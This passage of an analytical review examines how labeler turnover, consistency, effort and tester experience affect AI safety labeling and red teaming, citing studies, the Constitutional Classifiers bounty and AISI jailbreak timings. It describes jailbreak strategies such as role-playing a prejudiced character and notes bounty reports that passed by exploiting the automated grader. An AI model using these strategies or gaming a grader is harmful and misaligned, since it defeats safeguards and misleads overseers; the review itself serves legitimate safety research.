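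This was one person in one round, so it doesn't show what newcomers usually do. The newcomer may have been right more often than the others. But it illustrates a risk for any project that compares models over time. If one cohort labels the old model's outputs and another labels the new model's, the measured harm rate can change because the labelers are different.

Teams can reduce the gap before a newcomer starts. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes a project in which one of three labelers was replaced about halfway through preparing the training data. The replacement practiced on tweets that the others had already labeled and discussed the disagreements with a researcher. The new labeler began regular work only after becoming as consistent with the team as its original members had been with one another. Training a newcomer to match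 the team keeps the dataset uniform, but it also passes on the team's mistakes.

Much of the improvement may come from the first time labelers discuss their disagreements. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* reports that agreement within pairs of labelers increased after they labeled a first batch of posts and discussed their disagreements with a facilitator. However, the project measured percentage agreement, which can be high simply because most posts are harmless.

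### Whether people agree with themselves

A labeler who stays may still give the same text a different label the second time. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran asked people to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who completed both rounds and passed all the attention checks gave the same answer 74.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.49). Individual rates ranged from 20% to 91.6%.

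Half of the texts switched between English and German for the second round, but this doesn't explain the inconsistency, because people agreed with themselves slightly more often when the language changed (76.9%) than when it stayed the same (72.3%).

A simple model shows what such a figure implies for accuracy. Suppose each person has a settled view of every text, and each label departs from that view with probability e, independently each time. Two labels match if both follow the view or both depart from it:

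(1 − e)² + e² = 0.745

This gives e ≈ 0.15, so even if the settled views were always correct, the labels would be right only about 85% of the time. If people waver mainly on borderline texts, they depart from their settled views more than 15% of the time on average, so under these assumptions 85% is a ceiling.

A second experiment produced nearly the same result. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers labeled texts for four tasks and repeated the work after two weeks. They matched their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time overall and 74.4% of the time on offensive language. The researchers chose texts on which earlier labelers had disagreed, so the rate for ordinary texts should be higher. Of the 30 people who began, 14 did not complete both rounds of all four tasks, and the results don't measure their consistency.

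Most developers of language datasets would not notice this problem. The same researchers searched more than 80,000 publications in computational linguistics and found only 56 relevant ones that reported how well labelers agreed with themselves.

Better supervision may help. The hate speech study cites an earlier project on abusive language in which closely supervised experts had a kappa of 0.89 with their own earlier labels. But those experts labeled different texts and differed from crowdworkers in both knowledge and supervision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Expertise alone is not always enough. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports a label kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29 for an expert who reread Sumerian myths using a scheme the expert had designed.

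Some changes between rounds could be improvements. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated more closely with each other (0.678) than with each annotator's own first scores. They may have moved toward a shared understanding of the task. However, they had scored some of these texts very differently the first time, and scores for such texts would tend to move closer together on a second try even if neither annotator had learned anything.

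None of these studies compares new labelers with experienced ones. They do show that labels can change even when the same people assign them. A developer that keeps its whole team from one model to the next would still need them to relabel some old outputs to learn how much of a change in the harm rate comes from the labelers.

### Effort, AI use and sabotage

So far, wrong labels have mostly come from people who were trying to answer correctly. A worker may also know the right answer but not bother to give it, in which case training won't help.

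A long record of accepted work is weak protection against careless labeling. Mechanical Turk publishes each worker's approval rate, the share of their tasks that customers accepted. Chiang and Lee rejected any response in which the worker had marked no words, as their instructions had warned. On one dataset, about 17% of the responses from workers with approval rates above 80% were blank, compared with about 1.7% above 95%. The approval rate screened out the most blatant cases, but they found careless responses at every level, and some workers with the platform's "Master" qualification consistently did poor work.

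Of the studies here, only the image study directly measured effort over a long stay. Besides accuracy, Hata and colleagues measured variety, as the share of two-word sequences that a worker did not repeat across consecutive tasks. It fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. Most workers changed little, but about 7% of those describing images and 2% of those writing questions had come to rely on stock phrases that fit almost any picture.

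Their descriptions were still correct, so a check on accuracy alone would have missed the change. Safety labelers write nothing, but they might form a similar habit of clicking the usual answer after reading only the first line. The loss of variety matters more directly for people who write attacks.

Since 2023, workers have also been able to pass the task to a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers hired to summarize research abstracts had used a language model. The estimate was based on their keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognize machine-written text. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at around 30% when workers got no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use a language model and making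 it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

The rate of AI use may be lower for safety labels, because choosing between two answers takes one click, whereas summarizing is tedious and chatbots do it well. It could also be higher, because these estimates are more than three years old and AI models have since become much more capable and more widely used. AI use is also harder to detect when a worker submits a click instead of a written summary.

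The 2026 dismissals on OpenAI's projects show that the problem has reached the training of commercial models. Cox interviewed three contractors on these projects. One said such dismissals happened "all the time", and a contractor who had been dismissed said they had "needed a little boost". Contractors who review other people's work were instructed to look for an overall pattern and not to rely on AI detectors. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

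A developer who has paid for human judgment may treat it as an independent check on a model, even if the labelers used a chatbot. The chatbot's labels aren't necessarily worse than a tired person's, but if several labelers consult the same chatbot, their agreement will look like confirmation even though it comes from one source. If that chatbot is related to the model under test, both may also miss the same problems.

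Sabotage is rarer in the public record. A fourth contractor, who had worked on training models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This is a single anonymous account, and Cox doesn't say that the work involved safety. But it shows how someone with the skill to label accurately can choose not to, since a person has to recognize the best answer to avoid it reliably.

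Deliberately wrong answers reduce accuracy more than random ones. Suppose labelers correctly pick the more harmful of two outputs 85% of the time. If 5% of the labels come from a labeler who chooses at random, overall accuracy falls to about 83%. If they come from an equally skilled labeler who always reverses the answer, it falls to 81.5%. Gold questions should expose both kinds of labeler, unless the labelers can recognize the questions, and statistical methods that weight labelers by their reliability can limit the damage.

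No direct evidence appears to tie AI use or sabotage to short tenure, though a link in either direction is plausible. Contractors hired for a week have little to lose by being dismissed and may never learn why the labels matter. But those who stay for months have more time to discover which shortcuts go unnoticed, and may become resentful as the pay falls. The contractor who chose the worst answers recalled feeling guilty "at the start", which suggests that they had been doing this kind of work for some time.

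People who complete more work can do more damage. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, an average member of the prolific group produced about 1.6% of the attacks and the same share of the workers' own labels on them. Three dishonest workers from that group could have supplied the 5% in the example above, while it would have taken more than 60 of the occasional workers.

Checks for dishonest work can wrongly flag experienced workers. Cox describes reviewer instructions that list very fast work as one possible sign of AI use. Honest workers in the image study became about 25% faster with practice, so a reviewer who relied heavily on speed would be more likely to suspect the people who had stayed longest.

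## Does skill at finding model failures build up with time?

There is little evidence that people get better at attacking a model over weeks, although experience would seem to help more with this than with labeling, because a tester can find out what the model refuses, reuse what works and drop what fails. In the experiment that comes closest to testing for such improvement, workers fooled an unchanged model about as often in the last round as in the first. Another experiment produced clearly harder material after training, but it also gave workers expert feedback and removed the weaker ones.

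### Learning and selection

A group of testers can become more successful even if no individual tester improves. Suppose half the group succeed in 2% of their attacks and quit after a week, while the other half succeed in 10% and stay. The group's attack success rate rises from 6% in the first week to 10% afterward.

Rehiring the best testers has the same effect if their results reflect ability, but some will just have been lucky. If 100 testers each make 20 attacks with a 5% chance of success per attack, about eight will succeed three times or more. A vendor that rehired only those eight would see their success rate fall from at least 15% to about 5% in the next round, and might wrongly conclude that they had stopped trying.

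If testers get better with experience, a developer has a reason to keep the same people for a long time. If they differ only in ability, the developer could try out many people briefly and call back the good ones.

To tell the two apart, an analyst would need repeated attacks by identified people on an unchanged model. A suitable regression would be:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = aᵢ + b × log(1 + n) − d

Here p is the probability that an attack succeeds, aᵢ is the starting ability of person i, n is the number of attacks that person has already made, and d is the difficulty of the harmful request. If b is positive, people improve with practice. Selection, where the people who stay were better from the start, shows up separately as higher values of aᵢ. The regression on Anthropic's 2022 attacks included a baseline for each worker but no term for practice.

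Measuring whether testers gain skill over time requires keeping the model the same, because developers usually fix the flaws that testers report, and success rates can then fall even while the testers improve. If everyone starts on the same day, the analyst can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of changes to the model. Staggered hiring partly solves this, since newcomers and veterans then attack the same version. The organizer should also assign requests at random, because testers who can choose will probably take the easy ones first.

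### Twenty rounds against an unchanged model

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) came close to this design in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to fool a language model that judged whether a statement follows from a passage. The passages were ten paragraphs from old books. Each worker received one, wrote ten statements about it and saw the model's answer after each. Workers earned a bonus for every statement that fooled the model, if other workers later confirmed the correct answer.

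The researchers ran 20 rounds of about a day each. One group of 104 workers faced a model that never changed. They wrote 11,000 statements, about 106 each, and the share that fooled the model stayed roughly constant across rounds. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to differences in who took part.

We would expect this if people differ in ability and don't improve much. But Wallace and colleagues report the rate for each round, not for each worker. If newcomers kept replacing practiced workers, the average could stay flat even though individuals were learning. Workers may also have used up their best ideas, since the ten paragraphs never changed.

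Workers could also have learned too quickly for the improvement to show up between rounds. The researchers asked for ten statements per paragraph because this helped workers understand the model's behavior, and reported that it led to harder examples. A worker who did most of their learning in the first sitting would look equally skilled in every later round. The image labelers in the previous section similarly improved over their first few tasks and then leveled off.

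A separate group of 121 workers faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round on the statements collected so far. These workers fooled it less and less often. Their statements also became grammatically more complex from round to round, while those written against the unchanged model did not. Workers therefore seem to adapt when their usual statements stop earning bonuses. People who wrote simple statements may also have given up, and others may have taken their place.

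### A trained team over four months

The writers in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) had much more training, and their task was closer to safety work. The researchers recruited 20 people to write messages that a hate speech detector would misclassify. Ten worked for 12 weeks and ten for only the last four. They earned £16 an hour, attended a half-day training session and daily meetings, and received feedback after each of four rounds.

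The share of entries that tricked the detector fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. Vidgen and colleagues write that the team became more skilled, which could still be true because the researchers retrained the detector between rounds.

The researchers cite their detectors' lower scores on entries from later rounds as evidence of growing skill, but one detector scored higher on later entries. This was the detector that the team attacked in the first round, and it had trained only on older datasets. When the researchers later tested it on entries from all four rounds, it scored 45 out of 100 on the first round and 54, 66 and 61 on the others. Its score should have fallen if the entries had become harder for detectors in general.

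The writers didn't necessarily get worse. They wrote the first-round entries to trick that particular detector, and most of the later ones for its successors or with no detector to test them on. Some of what they learned may have been specific to the version they practiced on. If so, testers would have to relearn some of their skill for each new model.

The instructions also changed between rounds. In the second round, the researchers gave the team a list of known weaknesses to exploit. In the third and fourth, they had the writers use real hateful content for inspiration. Even a rising success rate would therefore have been weak evidence that practice was responsible.

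Retraining may also have made the detector harder to fool for veterans especially. In the second round, it performed well when the test included people whose writing it had trained on, but much worse on writing by people the researchers had held out of the training data. A veteran who kept the same style might therefore fool it less often each round, even while becoming more skilled.

The public dataset includes an ID for each writer, so outsiders could compare veteran writers with newcomers on the same version of the detector. The newcomers would have an advantage because the detector would already be adapted to the veterans' style. If the veterans still did better, that would suggest they had learned something, provided the two groups began with similar ability.

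### Practice, expert feedback and cuts

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of ways to get harder questions from crowdworkers. The workers wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages without interacting with a model. The researchers later tested how much better people did than models on those questions.

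The researchers randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four groups. One group only wrote questions, and another also had to explain each question. The other two groups took a tutorial, which only the top 60% passed, and then did three practice rounds. After each round, the workers got feedback and the lowest-rated fifth had to leave. In the expert-rated group, experts judged the work throughout. In the peer-rated group, experts judged the tutorial and the first practice round, and the best workers judged everything after that.

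Of the 150 people who finished the tutorial, 20% qualified for the final round. The planned cuts alone would have left about 31% (0.6 × 0.8³), so some of the others probably quit.

The table gives the gap between human and model accuracy, in percentage points, for two language models of the time. A larger gap means the questions were hard for the model but not for people.

| Group | RoBERTa, all sampled questions | RoBERTa, unanimous questions | UnifiedQA, all sampled questions | UnifiedQA, unanimous questions |
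|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 8.7 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Questions and explanations | 8.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Peer-rated | 11.3 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Expert-rated | 12.2 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

Nangia and colleagues rely mainly on questions whose answers people largely agreed on. On questions where everyone agreed, the expert-rated group's gap was about twice that of the group that only wrote questions. The benefit is less clear across all the sampled questions, some of which were ambiguous. Against UnifiedQA, the stronger model, the expert-rated group's gap was slightly smaller than that of workers with no training.

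Comparing the two trained groups suggests that practice was not the main cause. Both groups did the same kind of practice and faced similar cuts, but the peer-rated group gained less. Its questions became harder mostly between the first and second practice rounds, right after the only practice round that experts judged. The experts also agreed with one another more than the workers did, scoring 0.65 against 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

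The trial can't separate the effects of feedback and selection because the same expert ratings determined both. Separating them would require one group that received expert feedback but kept all its members, and another that lost its weakest members but received no feedback.

*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) reports a similar benefit on the task that Wallace and colleagues used. Models scored 5 points lower on examples collected with experts involved than on examples that crowdworkers wrote without them.

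Training of this kind is expensive if workers leave soon afterwards. In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, people who reached the expert-rated group's final round had spent an estimated six to seven hours in training and earned about $120 for it. That adds $12 to the cost of each question if the worker then writes ten, or $1.20 if the worker writes 100. Experts also spent an average of 30 minutes on each evaluation of a worker.

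These four studies are now mainly of historical interest. The models were far weaker than current ones, and the workers were trying to cause classification errors or write hard questions, not to obtain dangerous instructions. One sentence could be enough to succeed. Breaking a modern safeguard can take hours, so workers have more to learn and more time to learn it.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifier bounty

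*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty in which people tried to get past classifiers that Anthropic had added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers checked requests and answers and blocked harmful ones. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

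Anthropic invited 405 people, mostly from a pool of 800 applications. The researchers estimate that 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They also estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. If the active participants did nearly all the work, they averaged about 26 hours each, or between 18 and 41 across that interval.

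Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs. They divided time into blocks and counted a block as work if the participant sent at least one query in it. They chose the block length to match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. They note that people may have overstated their hours, which would make the total too high.

Applicants described themselves as new to jailbreaking, as part-timers or hobbyists, or as full-time bounty hunters. Most of those invited had jailbreaking experience. Anthropic also screened applicants by having Claude 3 Opus grade their applications for effort, skill and ethics. The participants were therefore probably more able than a random group of newcomers.

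None of the participants found a universal jailbreak. No single report succeeded on more than five of the ten questions when judged against the full detail of an unguarded model's answers, and no participant's combined reports succeeded on more than six.

The paper reports participants' experience separately from their best results, so it doesn't show whether the bounty hunters outperformed the newcomers or whether anyone improved. Anthropic may be able to answer both questions from its logs, which link queries to users and times. If the safeguard stayed the same during the program, those logs would be close to the data described earlier: repeated attacks by identified people on an unchanged system.

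For most of the program, participants could also resubmit a report once after learning which of their answers had passed. The difference between the two submissions would roughly measure how much people gained from feedback. It might overstate the gain for the whole group, since people who were close to success had the most reason to try again.

Some of what participants learned may have been about the grader. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring reports mainly exploited the automated grading and did not get around the safeguard. A tester who is repeatedly told which answers pass can learn to pass without getting better at finding dangerous failures.

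### How long experts need

Another way to estimate how much time testers need is to record how long experts take to break a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests for help with biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes to break, using a publicly known weakness. The second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

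Each of these times comes from a single success, so neither is a reliable estimate of the average. If past effort doesn't affect the chance of success, one success after seven hours is compatible with an average of anything from about 2 to 280 hours (a 95% confidence interval). The difference between the systems is better supported. If both were equally hard to break, one would take at least 42 times as long as the other in only about 5% of such comparisons.

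The 10-minute result also shows that testers don't have to build up all their skill themselves. Someone had already published the weakness, so a newcomer who had read about it might have done almost as well as the expert. Prior skill probably mattered more on the other system, which required a new jailbreak.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies greatly with the subject of the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. He attributed the difference to developers' investment in protecting against a narrow set of misuses.

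Experts took a similar amount of time in 2026. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that expert red teamers found the jailbreak and that it worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking their final version.

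The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

These times may already be out of date. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't say how many expert hours it takes to break. The company also checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work. An experienced tester may still know how to search for weaknesses, but their collection of working attacks loses value with each release.

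### Fifty hours of testing, divided two ways

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave testers at most 30 minutes per attempt, but lifted the limit for biosecurity questions because the testers lacked expertise in that field. Whether 30 minutes is enough depends partly on whether testers spend the time before a success mostly learning or mostly waiting for luck.

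Suppose that success takes 10 hours on average and that past effort does not matter, so a tester is as likely to succeed in the first hour as in the tenth. The chance of at least one success in T hours of testing is then:

P = 1 − e^(−T ÷ 10)

A developer with a budget of 50 hours could give 100 people 30 minutes each. Each person would have about a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − e^(−5), or 99%. That chance would be the same for five people with 10 hours each.

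Now suppose that people can't succeed during their first five hours, while they are learning, and that success then takes another 10 hours on average. Both plans still take 50 hours in total. The 100 people with 30 minutes each will never succeed, and the success rate in a half-hour trial would stay at zero however many people the developer added. The five people with 10 hours each have 25 productive hours between them, so their chance of success is 1 − e^(−2.5), or 92%.

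If everyone were equally able and learning were the only consideration, the best plan would be to give all 50 hours to one person. That person would learn only once, have 45 productive hours, and have a 99% chance of success.

Large differences in ability instead favor using many people for a short time each. Suppose there is no learning period, but only one person in five can break the safeguard at all, and those people take two hours on average. With 100 randomly chosen people working 30 minutes each, the chance of at least one success is about 99%. With five people working 10 hours each, it falls to 67%, mainly because there is a one-in-three chance that none of the five can break the safeguard.

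The expert times suggest that a short session can be enough to find failures in lightly protected categories. Many of the attacks on Anthropic's 2022 assistants also took workers only minutes each. For biological and cyber misuse, experts have needed five to seven hours, even with their previous experience. A half-hour session on those topics would mostly test whether someone already has a working method.

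A developer could look for a learning period by giving some testers 10 hours each and recording when each one first finds a model failure. If first successes became more frequent after the fifth hour, that would suggest people were learning or their earlier work was starting to produce results. A constant or falling rate would be harder to interpret because the most skilled testers tend to succeed early. Those still looking in the later hours are less skilled on average, which can hide any improvement they have made.

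## Does turnover make the attacks more varied or less?

Replacing testers can make attacks more varied, because each tester runs out of ideas and newcomers bring their own. It can also make attacks more repetitive, if newcomers all start with the same obvious attempts and leave before they get past them. No published study appears to compare the variety of attacks from stable and changing teams. The available evidence comes from bug bounties, writers of language datasets, and one group of first-time red teamers.

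Both effects can occur in the same project. Suppose every tester knows the same five tricks and tries those first, then uses two tricks that nobody else knows. A developer that pays for 700 attacks could divide them in several ways:

| Testers | Attacks per tester | Different tricks tried |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 7 | 205 |
| 10 | 70 | 25 |

The effect of turnover on variety depends on whether testers leave before or after they have used up their own ideas. Testers who leave after five attacks contribute only the obvious tricks, while those who leave after seven have contributed everything they know. Those who stay for 70 mostly repeat themselves unless they learn something new.

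### What each new bug hunter finds

Software companies have long paid outsiders to find security flaws, and their records show how much each additional person contributes. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for other organizations. The data run from late 2013 to February 2016. Programs with more hunters had more bugs, in this relation:

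bugs found ∝ (number of hunters)^1.10

A program with twice as many hunters therefore had about 2.14 times as many bugs. The count covers only bugs that earned a reward, which should exclude most duplicates, so the figure would have been well below two if the extra hunters had mostly found bugs that others had already found.

Individual hunters soon stopped finding bugs in a given program. The chance of finding a k-th bug in the same program fell as k^−1.85, so a tenth bug was about 1.4% as likely as a first. When Maillart and colleagues counted each hunter's bugs across all programs, the chance fell only as k^−1.05, so a tenth bug was about 9% as likely as a first. Many hunters who had stopped finding bugs in one program evidently found more in others.

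Maillart and colleagues argue that each person's skills and way of thinking suit some of a program's bugs and not others. They advise organizers to spend more on recruiting newcomers than on keeping people who have already done well. They also criticize Uber for using its bounty program to find security staff, since people who don't expect a job offer may lose interest.

This is fairly good evidence that newcomers find new flaws, but it has two weaknesses. A large product may have both more bugs and more hunters, so the comparison between programs doesn't show what would happen if one program doubled its hunters. Hunters may also have left before they ran out of ideas. In the simplest of the study's regressions, each new program that launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. The researchers had no data on hours worked, so they couldn't tell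 a hunter who had run out of ideas from one who had found easier money elsewhere.

The same ambiguity arises when reports decline across a whole program. *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, by Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, also examined HackerOne. It found that reports fell over time in a large portion of HackerOne's public programs, according to Penn State's article *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*. The article treats the decline as a sign that security was improving, but reports would also fall if hunters ran short of ideas or moved on.

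An earlier study, *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014), looked at both the number and the kinds of flaws people found. It analyzed 16,446 reports by 3,254 people on Wooyun, a Chinese platform for disclosing flaws in websites. Peters (2015) reports in *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* that the community found a wider variety of flaws as it grew. But it also covered more websites, and the new websites may have had different flaws.

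Experienced vulnerability hunters often specialize. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues (2021) traced who had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in four open-source projects. In the Linux kernel and Mozilla's software, 67 people or organizations had more than 20 reports each, and 34 of them had most of their reports in one of six broad categories, such as memory errors. A project that relied only on these specialists could receive many reports and still learn little about other kinds of flaw.

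In both projects, roughly half of the people who reported a vulnerability in a given year had never reported one to that project before. At Mozilla, though, the ten most prolific reporters typically took about three years to reach their most productive year. If Mozilla had replaced them every few months, it might have gained variety but lost many of its best finds.

Bug bounties are an imperfect guide to red teaming. Once a company fixes a software bug, bounty hunters have to look for another, whereas a red teamer can often reword an attack that works and use it again. Bounties also usually reward new findings, while a crowdworker paid the same for each task has less reason to avoid repetition.

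### The effective number of attackers

The number of people in a project says little about variety if a few of them do most of the work. A better measure is the effective number of attackers:

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first person's share of the attacks, s₂ is the second person's, and so on. If 20 people each write 5% of the attacks, the effective number is 20, but it drops close to 1 if one of them writes nearly all the attacks.

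In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, about 50 of some 300 workers wrote 80% of the attacks. The effective number is highest if each of the 50 wrote 1.6% and each of the other 250 wrote 0.08%:

1 ÷ (50 × 0.016² + 250 × 0.0008²) ≈ 77

The true number is lower, since some people in each group surely wrote more than others. Outsiders could calculate it exactly from the worker IDs in the public data.

Turnover raises this number automatically. Ten people who share the work equally for a year count as 10, but if the developer replaces all ten every month, the count for the year is 120. The attacks are no more varied if all 120 people use the same trick. An analyst can measure variety by applying the formula to kinds of attack, with s as the share of attacks of each kind.

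### The habits of prolific writers

Replacing a prolific writer adds variety only if people write differently from one another. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) show that people often do. They studied three datasets that crowdworkers wrote to train and test language models: MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), OpenBookQA (science questions) and CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge).

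The researchers first trained a language model to recognize each dataset's five most prolific writers from their text alone. It did well on CommonsenseQA, scoring 0.76 to 0.91 out of 1, and scored 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. It scored below 0.5 on MNLI, where the work was less concentrated among a few writers.

They then tested whether a model trained on some people's questions could answer other people's. For each dataset, they held out five groups of five people who had written little and trained the model on everyone else's work. They compared its accuracy on the held-out groups' work with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size.

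| Dataset | Writers | Effective number of writers, at most | Change in accuracy on unseen writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 380 | 67 | −4.6 to +2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 12 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 10 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

The effective numbers follow from the shares of the five most prolific writers, on the assumption that everyone else wrote equally often.

In OpenBookQA, accuracy fell sharply for all five groups. The occasional writers may have phrased their questions differently from the prolific ones, or their questions may have been harder. Geva and colleagues tested these explanations only for the prolific writers. They held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of that person's questions into the training data. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. Those questions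 were no easier than before, so the model must have been learning the writer's habits. In MNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was less affected because its annotation work was less concentrated among a few people and because it was larger, with about 400,000 examples compared with 5,000 to 11,000 in the other two datasets. Three datasets are too few to separate these possible causes.

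The same problem could affect safety filters. A filter trained on attacks by a few prolific people may learn to recognize their phrasing and then do better on test attacks by those people than on attacks by anyone else. The hate speech detector in the previous section had this weakness. Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for training and test data, which is easier for a developer whose workforce keeps changing.

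Long stays may make the problem slightly worse, since the workers who described images came to repeat their own phrases a little more.

### Do newcomers repeat one another?

The best evidence on what people try in their first session comes from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Its 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans stereotype as less capable. After 20 minutes of instruction, each had 45 minutes to make a chatbot produce harmful statements about people like themselves. They made 82 attacks, about four each, and judged 52 successful.

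The participants' techniques overlapped a great deal. Seventeen of the 20 participants asked the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and 37 of the 82 attacks did this. One participant used the approach in five of eight attacks, casting the chatbot as a best friend in one and a senior manager in another. The researchers sorted the attacks into six strategies, and some attacks used more than one. Counting each use separately, the effective number of strategies is about 4.3.

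Role-play was the most popular strategy and worked in 70% of attacks, but pushing the chatbot to make an already hostile conversation more aggressive worked all nine times. The samples are small, and the participants themselves judged whether an attack had succeeded.

The situations participants described varied more than their techniques. One participant, a private tutor, had the chatbot imagine a parent who interviews a tutor and then mocks the tutor on the phone to a friend. Others chose a job interview, a blind date or a family meal. Newcomers may therefore add more new subjects than new techniques. High turnover might help a developer learn whether its model insults people in unexpected settings, but it might help much less with finding new ways around a safeguard.

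Most participants struggled at first and improved after their first success, and 14 of the 20 said they needed more than the 45 minutes they had. In terms of the earlier example, they may have left just as they finished the obvious tricks. The study didn't test this, because nobody continued for a second session and there were no experienced red teamers to compare them with.

### Instructions as a rival cause

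Kim and colleagues gave the participants a card with six suggested strategies, and most kept it open while they worked. Five of the six strategies the researchers later identified were on the card, and those five account for 91% of the uses. The repetition may therefore reflect the card more than the participants' inexperience.

When a developer replaces its testers and rewrites their instructions at the same time, a change in the variety of attacks could come from the new testers or the new instructions. The developer could find out which by giving each version of the instructions to some newcomers and some veterans.

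Red-teaming instructions vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. Anthropic's 2022 instructions listed sample topics, such as asking how to rob a bank, and encouraged workers to make up their own. Meta told testers in one exercise to keep messages under about 30 words, which would rule out long fictional scenarios. The review lists durations for only nine of the 38 human exercises, ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks, which is too few to tell whether longer exercises produce more varied attacks.

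The researchers then used an AI attacker to test the effect of the instructions' wording. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The same AI model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried them on five target models. Another AI model judged the responses.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
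|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The attacker was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the instructions, but it is less clear which feature caused them. The researchers compared the original sets that had examples and definitions with those that didn't, rather than adding or removing these features themselves. With only five sets, some other difference between them could explain the results.

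They did control how detailed the instructions were. For threats to people's autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% when the instructions named only the general risk to 15.3% when they named a specific harm. For psychological harm, it was 20.7% with the general risk, 16.0% at the middle level and 22.7% with the specific harm. A developer therefore can't assume that more specific instructions will always raise or always lower the success rate.

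No people took part in the experiment, which measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how varied they were. Human testers may ignore instructions or draw on experience that an AI attacker lacks. Still, two cohorts with different instructions could get different success rates even if they were equally skilled.

### Testers' backgrounds and the harms they find

New testers are more likely to find new harms if their lives differ from those of the people they replace. A developer that replaces one American crowdworker with another of the same age and education may get attacks on the same topics. The tutor in the Korean study based an attack on older colleagues' accounts of parents who wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. Someone who had never faced that prejudice might not have thought of it.

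People's backgrounds also affect which answers they notice as harmful. The problem the Korean participants found most often, 35 times, was an unstated assumption that people from regional universities were inferior. In 27 cases, they found that the chatbot presented discrimination as a fact of life. They also objected when it advised people to overcome discrimination through their own efforts. A tester from a prestigious university might have considered the same advice helpful.

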